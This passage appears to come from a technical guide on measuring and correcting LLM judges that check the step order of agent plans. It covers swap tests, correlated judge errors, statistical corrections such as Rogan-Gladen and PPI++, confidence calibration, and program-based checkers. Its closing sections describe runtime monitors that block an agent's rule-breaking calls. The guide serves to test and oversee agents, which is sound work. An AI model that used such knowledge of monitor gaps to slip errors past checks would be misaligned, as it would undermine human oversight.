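A sensible starting point is to use a separate call for each constraint that is dangerous to violate, leave preferences out of the prompt, and have a person review whatever the judge flags. If that produces too many false alarms, the tester can try the constraints in small groups and see whether the judge still catches the errors.

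### More runs or more judges

Running the judge several times makes its verdicts more consistent, but does little to correct errors it makes every time. Mohammadi ran the step judge three times per case, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. This took 30 seconds per case instead of 10. The majority vote caught 84% of the faults, compared with 86% for a single run, and raised one false alarm.

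The vote missed 42 of the 50 made-up promises, and in 32 of these cases none of the three runs had flagged the error. Accepting a flag from any single run would have raised the detection rate for this fault from 16% to 36% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. That may be worth it when a missed error is dangerous.

Using different models helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

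independent votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If the judges had been independent, the expected number would have been fewer than one. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the best judge was right on 84.2% and the majority vote on 77.7%.

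*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate models were especially likely to share errors, making the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Of the combinations tested, mixing these models with open ones gave the most accurate majority vote.

When most judges share a weakness, a majority vote can overrule the one that doesn't, so a vote would have been a poor choice in the surgical study. The six judges made so few correct rejections that, even with the most favourable overlap, at least four of them could have agreed on at most 27 of the 71 misordered plans. Claude 4.5 Sonnet alone caught 57. The vote would have rejected at most 8 valid plans, compared with Claude's 73, but its J would have been at most 0.38, below Claude's 0.42.

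### Building a swap test

A swap test compares four versions of each plan. The steps of the Saturday plan are to switch off the circuit (A), replace the socket (B), switch the circuit back on (C), dig a hole (D), plant the sapling (E) and take the recycling out (F).

| Version | Order | Valid? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A, B, C, D, E, F | Yes | How often the judge objects to a good plan |
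| Free swap | A, B, D, C, E, F | Yes | Whether it objects to any unusual order |
| Constrained swap | B, A, C, D, E, F | No | Whether it notices a broken ordering constraint |
| Step removed | B, C, D, E, F | No | Whether it notices a missing step |

The free swap is the control. Digging the hole before switching the circuit back on is untidy, because someone has to go out to the garden with the power still off, but the plan works. A judge that objects to this version is reacting to the unusual order rather than to a broken constraint. The last version removes step A, one of the two steps in the constrained swap. In both the constrained swap and this last version, someone works on a live socket, and the only difference is whether the plan includes switching off the power.

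A few precautions make the results easier to interpret:

- The two swaps should involve steps that are about equally far apart, since a larger change may be easier to notice.
- Somebody has to confirm that the free swap really is harmless and that the constrained one really does break the plan. If the steps between the swapped pair depend on either of them, the swap may break several constraints at once.
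- The steps need new numbers after the swap. A list numbered 2, 1, 3 gives the answer away.
- The judge should see each version in a separate conversation, so that it can't compare them.
- Plans whose originals the judge rejects should stay in the test, because dropping them would hide its false alarms.

Rahmani and colleagues followed the same principle in StepBench, where they made every task from the same set of procedures. If a model scores differently on ordering steps than on finding wrong ones, the reason can't be that one task used easier procedures.

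### Fifty plans

Suppose a tester makes the four versions of 50 plans and gives all 200 to Judge X.

| Version | Flagged (of 50) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 40% |
| Free swap | 22 | 44% |
| Constrained swap | 30 | 60% |
| Step removed | 45 | 90% |

Judge X detects 60% of the ordering errors but also flags 40% of the originals, so its paired discrimination is 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.20. (J is also 0.20, because the valid and invalid plans match one to one.) Harmless swaps raised the share of flagged plans by 0.04, to 0.44, so only 0.60 − 0.44, or 0.16, is due to the broken constraint. For a missing step, paired discrimination is 0.50, so Judge X detects missing steps far more reliably than misplaced ones.

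The control matters even more for some other judges. All three judges in the next table detect 60% of the constrained swaps.

| | Originals flagged | Free swaps flagged | Constrained swaps flagged | Paired discrimination | Part due to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 40% | 44% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Judge Y | 10% | 56% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Judge Z | 4% | 6% | 60% | 0.56 | 0.54 |

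Judge Y objects to almost any departure from the usual order, whether or not the plan still works, so it would reject many good plans from an agent that does things in an unusual but valid way. Judge Z misses just as many errors, but its objections to a plan's order are usually justified. Without the free swaps, Judge Y would look nearly as good as Judge Z.

Wu and colleagues used a similar control in their test on wikiHow procedures. By the same subtraction, about 0.45 of their judge's response was due to order.

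A test on 50 plans can reveal a large effect but not a small one. Suppose Judge X flags 12 plans only after the constrained swap and 4 only after the free swap. If it couldn't tell the two kinds of swap apart, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 8% of the time. With 200 plans and the same rates, the split would be 48 to 16, and one at least that uneven would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

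A larger test can also vary the distance between the swapped steps. Hariharan and colleagues suspected that their judges had trouble linking distant steps, and the Saturday plan can be used to check this. In the order A, B, C, D, E, F, steps A and B are next to each other. The order A, D, E, F, B, C is also valid, but it puts three steps between them. Swapping A and B breaks the same single constraint in both orders. If the judge catches the error in the first order but misses it in the second, distance is the likely reason.

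Errors inserted by a program may be easier to catch than real ones. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B play the support agent in 60 cases, and in 13 of them it stopped too early. The judge that saw and checked every step caught only 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that the program inserted. In the ones it missed, the agent's reply read as if it had resolved the case. Testers who have misordered plans from real use should therefore add them to the test, even if they have only a few.

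The same test can compare set-ups, for example with and without written constraints, or with one constraint per call and with ten. If a tester tries many set-ups and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will partly reflect luck, so the final figures should come from plans that were not used to choose the set-up.

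## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

Teams often estimate the share of an agent's plans that are valid by reporting the share a judge accepts. Even a judge that did well in a swap test makes errors that can push this estimate far above or below the true share. If people also label some of the plans, a team can use this calibration set to estimate the judge's error rates and correct the reported share.

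### Why the accepted share is biased

A judge accepts most of the valid plans and also the invalid ones it misses:

accepted share = true share × acceptance rate on valid plans + (1 − true share) × (1 − detection rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the problem using a judge that accepts 90% of valid outputs and detects 70% of invalid ones. If 40 of 100 plans are valid, this judge accepts 36 of them and 18 of the 60 invalid ones, for a score of 54%. If 90 are valid, it accepts 81 of them and 3 of the 10 invalid ones, for a score of 84%. The two kinds of error cancel out only if 75% of the plans are valid. Judging more plans makes the score more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

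### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen solved the same problem for medical screening, where an imperfect test gives a misleading estimate of how common a disease is. Since Youden's J is the detection rate plus the acceptance rate on valid plans, minus 1, the equation above simplifies to:

accepted share = true share × J + 1 − detection rate

Rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (accepted share + detection rate − 1) / J

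For the judge that reported 54%, this is (0.54 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 40%, which is right.

The corrected share is still uncertain, because both error rates are estimates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − t)² × d(1 − d)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Here *a* is the share of *n* plans that the judge accepted, and *t* is the corrected share. The detection rate *d* is estimated from *m₀* plans that people labelled invalid, and the acceptance rate *s* from *m₁* plans they labelled valid. A 95% interval is about *t* plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

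Judging more plans shrinks only the term with *n*. The other two terms depend on the human labels, so they limit the precision no matter how many plans the judge scores. A weak judge's scores are much harder to correct precisely because the variance is divided by J². Halving J doubles the width of the interval if everything else stays the same.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between invalid and valid plans:

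m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/a − 1) × √[(1 − d) / (1 − s)]

Suppose the judge accepts half of all plans, misses 20% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. The formula gives 1 × √4 = 2, so the tester should label about twice as many invalid plans as valid ones. The tester first labels about ten of each to get rough error rates, then uses those rates to divide the remaining labels between the two groups. The formula assumes that the judge is right about nearly all valid plans and nearly all invalid ones, so it can give a poor split for a judge that misses most ordering errors.

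Lee and colleagues give an example in which a judge with the same error rates as before accepts 30% of plans. They estimate that about 200 labels, split equally, would give an interval narrower than 0.1. This looks optimistic, since their interval formula gives a width of about 0.13 with 200 labels and falls below 0.1 only with roughly 360. The example is also a favourable case. A judge with these error rates would accept 30% of plans even if none were valid, so the corrected share of valid plans is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If half the plans were valid, 200 labels would give an interval about 0.18 wide.

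Labelling 200 random plans and ignoring the judge would give a confidence interval about 0.14 wide. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction does better than this, assuming that judging is free. A judge that is equally good at accepting valid plans and detecting invalid ones has to be right more than about 85% of the time on each, and more often still if nearly all or nearly none of the plans are valid. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

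### When 95% accepted means 60% valid

Suppose a hospital has Gemini 3 Pro judge a very large batch of surgical plans. Unknown to the hospital, 60% are valid and 40% have steps in the wrong order. In the gastric bypass study by Li and colleagues, Gemini accepted 190 of 191 valid plans and rejected 8 of the 71 plans whose only fault was the order of their steps. At these rates, it would accept 95% of the hospital's batch.

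The hospital corrects this figure with Gemini's detection rate from the whole study, in which Gemini caught 125 of 199 invalid plans (63%). The corrected share is 93%, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 95%. This is 33 percentage points too high, and the narrow interval makes it look trustworthy. The detection rate is wrong for this batch because 117 of the 125 plans Gemini caught had content errors, and the hospital's plans have none.

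Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive a formula for this kind of bias. If the acceptance rate on valid plans is right and only the detection rate is wrong, it reduces to:

bias = (1 − true share) × (assumed detection rate − actual detection rate) / assumed J

For the hospital, this is 0.40 × (0.63 − 0.11) / 0.62, or about 0.33.

With the detection rate for ordering errors (8 of 71, or 11%), the correction gives the correct answer, 60%. But J is only 0.11, and the approximate 95% interval is 32% to 88%, even if Gemini judges a million plans. A small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend changes the interval to about 42% to 90%, which isn't much more useful. If Gemini had caught the errors in 10 of the 71 plans instead of 8, the same accepted share would give 68%.

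Narrowing the interval to five points on either side would take about 3,800 labelled plans, even with the best possible split. Labelling about 370 random plans from the batch would give the same precision without the judge.

The correction therefore needs a detection rate for each type of fault, weighted by how common that type is in the batch. To find the weights, people usually have to check a random sample of the batch, which already gives an estimate of the valid share. Weighting also can't correct the scores of a judge that accepts valid and misordered plans at nearly the same rate. If J were zero, the accepted share would be the same whether all the plans were valid or none were, and the formula would divide by zero.

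The human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the judge's measured error rates then show how often it disagrees with the annotators, not how often it is wrong. The annotators' errors can be corrected for if their rates are known and if people and the judge make mistakes independently. Independence is doubtful for ordering errors, since a smoothly written plan may lead both to miss the same error.

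### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from human labels on a random sample of the plans and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise. A refined version, PPI++, calculates:

corrected share = h + λ × (a − b)

Here *h* is the share of the sample that people found valid, *b* is the share of the sample that the judge accepted, and *a* is the share of the remaining plans that it accepted. If the judge accepts more of the remaining plans than of the sample, the sample was probably a little worse than the rest, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ sets the size of this adjustment. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original PPI.

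PPI++ uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. When the batch is much larger than the sample, this λ is the share of accepted plans that are valid minus the share of rejected plans that are valid. In the hospital's batch, 63% of the accepted plans and 7% of the rejected ones are valid, so λ is about 0.56. If people found 58% of the sample valid, and Gemini accepted 94.5% of the sample and 95.2% of the rest, the estimate would be 58 + 0.56 × (95.2 − 94.5), or 58.4%.

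The table shows what each method would give on average for the hospital's batch.

| Method | Human labels | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 95% | Very narrow, around 95% |
| Rogan-Gladen, all types of fault | 191 valid and 199 invalid plans from the study | 93% | 91–95% |
| Rogan-Gladen, ordering errors | 191 valid and 71 misordered plans from the study | 60% | 32–88% |
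| Human labels alone | 262 random plans from the batch | 60% | 54–66% |
| PPI++ | The same 262 plans | 60% | 54–66% |

PPI++ avoids the failure of Rogan-Gladen, but it hardly improves on using the human labels alone, reducing the margin of error only from 5.9 points to 5.8. With a better judge, whose rates were both 90%, the margin would fall to 3.6 points, the same as if people had labelled 2.7 times as many plans.

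Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the original PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, with labels for a random 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and two similar methods, but 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, which rules out very little for a number between 0 and 1.

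PPI++ is therefore the better choice when people can label a random sample of the batch. Rogan-Gladen is useful when the labels come from outside the batch, because it stays accurate even if the labelled set and the batch have different shares of valid plans, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept half the outputs in the new batch correct and varied that share in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, while PPI did not.

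If labels are scarce, it can help to restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) did this separately for outputs grouped by the judge's confidence. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested. The method works because a judge's error rates usually vary, but it would help less if the judge were equally confident about valid and misordered plans.

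People can also label a larger share of some kinds of plans than others, provided they choose the plans at random with known probabilities. If they check a random half of the plans the judge rejected and a random tenth of those it accepted, each checked rejection counts as two plans and each checked acceptance as ten. Ameur and colleagues recommend random audits of this kind as the default when there is a budget for human labels.

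Auditors should fix the number of labels in advance. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, an auditor recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of up to 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true value at every check in only about 54% of runs. An auditor who stops as soon as the interval looks convincing may therefore stop at one that misses the true value. Intervals that allow for repeated checking contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of runs, but they are wider.

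### One calibration set for two agents

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every agent can reverse a comparison between agents, though it avoids the expense of labelling each agent's plans separately. Suppose all of Agent A's faulty plans have ordering errors, all of Agent B's have content errors, and Gemini judges both agents' plans with the error rates from the surgical study.

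| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of valid plans | 60% | 80% |
| Share Gemini accepts | 95% | 83% |
| Corrected with one shared detection rate | 93% | 73% |
| Corrected with each agent's own detection rate | 60% | 80% |

Agent B is 20 points better, but after the shared correction it appears 20 points worse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen.

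| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead, in percentage points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a set for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, a set for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its 95% intervals were entirely below zero. With separate calibration sets, Rogan-Gladen no longer produced a confident wrong answer, but its intervals were at least about 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead.

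Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before reusing a calibration set. A large difference is a good reason not to reuse the set, but a small one doesn't prove that reuse is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included zero.

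PPI++ still needs the extra labels. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ reuses one calibration set for several models, the only λ that removes the bias is 1/J, which makes the method equivalent to Rogan-Gladen.

A judge's accuracy may also depend on the length of the plan. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three judges grading web agents recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of recordings, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. The longer tasks may have differed in other ways, but an agent could score lower simply because it takes more steps.

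### Correct on average, wrong about the plan

A correction changes the average and leaves every verdict as it was. The table shows 1,000 plans from the hospital's batch.

| | Gemini accepts | Gemini rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 600 valid plans | 597 | 3 |
| 400 misordered plans | 355 | 45 |

With enough labels, the hospital could learn that 60% of the plans are valid, but it still wouldn't know which 355 of the 952 plans Gemini accepted are misordered. Gemini's acceptance lowers the chance that a plan is misordered from 40% to 37%. The hospital could use the corrected average to decide whether to keep developing the planning system, but not whether to follow a particular plan.

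This judge's approval is very weak evidence that a plan is correctly ordered, but its objections are worth reading, since 45 of the 48 plans it rejected are misordered.

### When a judge says it is 95% sure

A judge's confidence might help identify doubtful plans. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in three ways: they asked the model how sure it was, ran it ten times and counted how often it gave the same answer, and read the probability it assigned to each possible verdict.

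A judge's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right, so that about 80% of verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, a tester groups the verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in the group.

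*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) gives figures for Anthropic's Fable 5 answering questions in the study's "clean" condition.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59% | 1 | 40.0% | 100.0% |
| 60–79% | 5 | 71.2% | 80.0% |
| 80–89% | 20 | 86.2% | 65.0% |
| 90–100% | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |

The expected calibration error is about 4.5 percentage points, and the 20 answers in the 80–89% group account for about three quarters of it. Fable 5 separated its answers by confidence better than the other models in the study. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence of 90% or more, so its confidence scores do little to distinguish one answer from another.

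Judges in 2025 were often badly overconfident. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right on 50% of 350 difficult comparisons, with an expected calibration error of 39 points. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

Overconfident scores can still be useful for ranking. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model how likely it was to solve each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 10% of them. Yet if we pick at random one problem it solved and one it didn't, there is a 71% chance that it had given the solved one the higher probability. A judge with similar overconfidence can help decide which plans people should check first.

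A tester can use human labels to lower inflated percentages. One method, temperature scaling, converts each probability to log-odds, divides it by a number fitted to the labels and converts it back. Dividing by 2, for example, turns 95% into 81%. The fitted number may not work for another task. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested such adjustments across eight kinds of task, mostly with small judges. An adjustment fitted on one task and used on another had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task.

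Temperature scaling doesn't make a judge better at telling valid plans from invalid ones, because it doesn't change how the judge ranks them. Low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a judge can tell them apart either. If Gemini assigned a 63% chance of being valid to every plan it accepted in the hospital's batch, those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the 355 misordered plans.

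Some systems accept a judge's verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, and send the rest to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set this threshold so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit. But the limit applies to all errors together, so if ordering errors are rare, a judge can meet it while missing every one, just as it can pass the Alternative Annotator Test. Confidence can also be misleading. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on prose without a reference answer, every LLM judge tested was confident but close to guessing.

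### False alarms when faults are rare

When faulty plans are rare, most of a judge's flags can be false alarms even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 plans are faulty, and a judge flags all 100 but also 1% of the good ones. It raises 999 false alarms, so its precision (the share of its flags that are right) is only about 9%.

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on the costs. At that rate, people review 11 plans for every fault they find, which is worthwhile if a review costs $10 and a missed fault costs $5,000. It is no longer worthwhile if reviewers get so used to false alarms that they stop checking the plans properly.

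*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case at MagicSchool, whose AI products millions of teachers use. Its LLM judges look for problems such as unsafe advice, false claims and responses that break off. Over six months they flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second judge did not confirm 94% of those failures. Once, an upgrade to a judge's underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product hadn't got worse. Error rates measured before such an upgrade can't safely be used to correct scores produced after it.

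The team made three changes to 21 judges:

- A response failed only if every run of the judge failed it, with up to five runs.
- Each judge used whichever model worked best for its task.
- Many of the instructions became more lenient. Some judges now had to ignore debatable faults, some had to ignore isolated ones, and some had to assess the response as a whole instead of failing it over a single item on a checklist.

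On 2,482 artificial test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, raising precision from 0.6% to 48.9%. The judges also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate set written to test the judges.

The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures are uncertain. The team chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases, so the results on new cases could be worse. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but fixed rules decided whether many of the earlier ones were correct, which may explain part of the rise in correct flags. The severe failures were deliberately obvious, so catching all of them shows little about subtler ones.

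Some of these changes would be risky for a judge of plans. An ordering error is usually an isolated fault, with two steps swapped in an otherwise good plan, so an instruction to ignore isolated faults could make the judge miss it. Requiring every run to flag an error also misses real ones. If a judge flags a misordered plan in 60% of runs and the runs are independent, three runs will all flag it only 22% of the time, and five runs only 8%. Rohlfs and colleagues accept these misses because their flags guide later changes to the product and don't block anything in real time. They consider the rule unsuitable for front-line moderation, and it would be equally unsuitable for a judge that decides whether an agent may carry out a plan.

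Five other judges at MagicSchool never became precise enough. They checked a response against every instruction in a long conversation, a task similar to checking a plan against a long list of ordering constraints. Even with the best settings, they flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases. The team concluded that it would be better to decide which instructions mattered most and build a separate judge for each.

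## Checking the order with a program

A short program can check an ordering constraint that someone can state exactly, so no LLM judge is needed. The program will give the same answer every time, however fluently the plan is written. But somebody has to write the constraint in a form the program can use and match the plan's steps to names the program recognises.

### One rule in three forms

Take a rule from a refund desk like the one Mohammadi simulated: no refund before an eligibility check.

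| Form | The rule |
|---|---|
| Precedence list | check eligibility → issue refund |
| Preconditions and effects | "Issue refund" requires "eligibility confirmed", which "check eligibility" makes true |
| Temporal logic | (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund |

A precedence list consists of pairs of steps, and the program only compares their positions. That is enough for many plans, but the program ignores the steps' results and anything that happens between them. It will pass a plan that checks one customer order and refunds another, as well as the Saturday plan that restores the power just before the socket work.

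A plan validator such as VAL tracks the state, so it catches the socket error. VAL needs a file of action definitions, a file with the starting state and goal, and the plan. If the definitions specify that changing an order cancels its eligibility, VAL will reject a plan that checks an order, changes it and then refunds it; otherwise, it will accept the plan.

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, applies them to a single sequence of moments. The formula in the table allows a plan if no refund happens until a check does, or if no refund ever happens. The second condition is needed because "until" on its own requires a check to happen eventually, which would rule out a plan that only answers a question about delivery.

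A program called a model checker searches the possible runs of a system for one that breaks the formula. This search is unnecessary for a fixed list of steps, but it helps when a plan branches, for example into one path for eligible orders and another for the rest. LTL can also require a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it.

### Running a misordered plan

Suppose an agent plans to verify the customer, look up the order, issue the refund, check eligibility and reply. The simplest checker goes through the plan once, keeping a list of completed steps.

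| Step | Completed so far | Must already be complete | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the customer | Nothing | Nothing | Pass |
| 2. Look up the order | Step 1 | Nothing | Pass |
| 3. Issue the refund | Steps 1 and 2 | Check eligibility | Fail |

The program stops at step 3 and reports that the eligibility check is missing at that point, even though the check appears at step 4. A judge that looks mainly at which steps are present might accept the plan because it includes the check.

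### When a language model writes the formulas

Language models can write the formal version themselves. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on plans from a simplified version of the benchmark PlanBench, in which the only answers were "valid" and "invalid". GPT-4o and GPT-5 translated each plan into a Kripke structure, a map of possible states and the moves between them, with labels for what is true in each state.

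In the translation, each fact became a variable, usually true or false, and the starting situation set the variables' first values. Each action became an update that required the action's preconditions to hold, and a counter kept the actions in order. The language model also wrote the goal as an LTL formula, and a model checker called NuSMV checked whether the plan satisfied it.

GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 96.3% this way, but it scored 99.7% in the study's baseline, where the models judged the plans directly. The other rates in the table follow from the published precision and recall, with "valid" as the positive class.

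| Model and method | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans rejected | Youden's J | F1 | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, translation | 93% | 99% | 0.93 | 96.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5, direct judgment | >99% | >99% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, translation | 46% | 60% | 0.06 | 51.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgment | 68% | 97% | 0.65 | 80.0% | 0% |

The rates leave out translations that produced no verdict, most of which failed because of errors in the code. Counting those as mistakes would lower GPT-5's accuracy with translation from 95.9% to 89.3%. Translation also took three times as long as direct judgment.

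GPT-5's translations were therefore almost perfect in syntax but less accurate in meaning. Ramani and colleagues report that some of them passed the model checker without fully reflecting the plan's intent. Their standard goal formula, F(goal), is also too weak, because it only requires the goal to hold at some point. If the goal is a clean hall, a plan in which someone mops the hall and then tracks mud through it would satisfy the formula.

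This is a poor result for translation, but it doesn't show that judges can replace programs. PlanBench states its rules in the prompt, and newer models do best when they are given the rules that way. The study also doesn't count misordered plans separately. The models had to translate the rules again for every plan, so they could make new mistakes each time. A company with a stable procedure can translate its rules once, have someone check the translation, and reuse it.

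*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) also has a language model write LTL, in this case for household robots. A language model then looks at each action with its neighbours and decides whether to keep it, move it, remove it or add a missing step. No model checker applies the formula, and according to the published algorithm, the step names are the only part of it that the language model receives.

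In their tea-making example, the formula is F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve). All six orders of the three steps satisfy it, including those where the tea is served before the water is heated. Enforcing the order would take a nested formula: F(heat water ∧ F(add tea ∧ F(serve))).

Predictably, the formula made little difference. Plans averaged 9.47 order errors with the full system, 9.80 without the formula and 16.48 without the language model's check. These counts are a loose measure of order because Grigorev and colleagues count every position at which a plan differs from the reference, so one extra step at the start can make every later step count as an error.

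### SAGE and LOGIV

Three newer systems use a program to check plans. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker of about 250 lines for a simulated household robot. It works like the check of the refund plan, but it tracks where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, and what is open or switched on. If a step fails, a language model rewrites only the rest of that subtask. Checking a plan takes 0.008 milliseconds on a computer small enough for a robot to carry.

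Across four language models and 38 tasks, the checker blocked 206 actions before the robot could attempt them. For a planner with no other safeguards, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. Three planners with more structure gained between 1.6 and 8.1 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. A plan can satisfy every precondition without completing the task, and on another benchmark the checker made smaller models' plans more executable but no more likely to be correct.

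*LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses VAL with two-armed robots. People define the actions in advance, a classical planner finds a plan, and VAL checks it before the robot moves. The system then records which step supplies each condition that a later step needs.

During execution, a vision-language model reads the camera images, and the system checks whether those conditions still hold. Suppose the robot places a bridge support and then knocks it out of position while reaching for the beam. The support step is complete, but the beam step's precondition no longer holds. No check made in advance could catch this. The system plans a repair, joins it to the remaining steps, and uses VAL to check the combined plan.

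The average success rate without deliberate disturbances rose from 71.7% to 82.3% on one set of ten simulated tasks, and from 42.3% to 57.7% on another. Much of the gain probably comes from having any way to recover, since three other recovery methods averaged 77% to 78% on the first set and 50% to 53% on the second. On real robots, successes rose from 12 to 17 out of 30, which could easily be due to chance.

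Checking repaired plans with VAL helped the robot recover from disturbances more than it helped it finish tasks. In 100 attempts with disturbances, removing this check lowered the share of broken conditions that the robot restored from 72% to 62%, and the share of tasks it completed from 60% to 57%. Without the dependency checks, task completion fell to 48%. A classical planner rarely produces an invalid plan, so VAL's main use here was probably to catch repairs that conflicted with the remaining steps. There are more errors for VAL to catch when a language model writes the whole plan, as GPT-4 did in the early Blocksworld test.

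### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks both the plan and its execution for agents that handle airline bookings, shop orders and computer files. One of its rules resembles the refund rule. Before cancelling a reservation, the agent must check that same reservation and confirm that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights.

In one example, the plan is to look up the reservation, work out how long ago the customer booked, and cancel if that was within the past 24 hours. A verification program called Dafny follows every branch of the plan and keeps a log of the calls. On the branch that cancels, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so Dafny rejects the plan before the agent acts.

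A monitor then compares each call with the rules during execution. If the agent tries to cancel too early, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The agent also has a simplified plan that shows the remaining steps.

Across 207 tasks and four language models, no run with Soteria broke a rule. The best result for any alternative was 93% of tasks without a violation. But a perfect score was likely because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. Agents with Soteria also completed, on average, 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as agents with the best alternative, which is a more informative result.

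That comparison counts a completed task as a failure if the agent broke a rule. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the file tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, so the safeguards may have prevented some runs from reaching the right result. For shop orders, Soteria raised success to 90.4%. The unguarded agent completed only 53.5%, even when violations are ignored, because it often gathered everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human.

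On the 50 airline tasks, He and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4 mini: no violation | GPT-5.4 mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: no violation | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Plan checked in advance | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Reusable sub-plans added | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Every call checked as well | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

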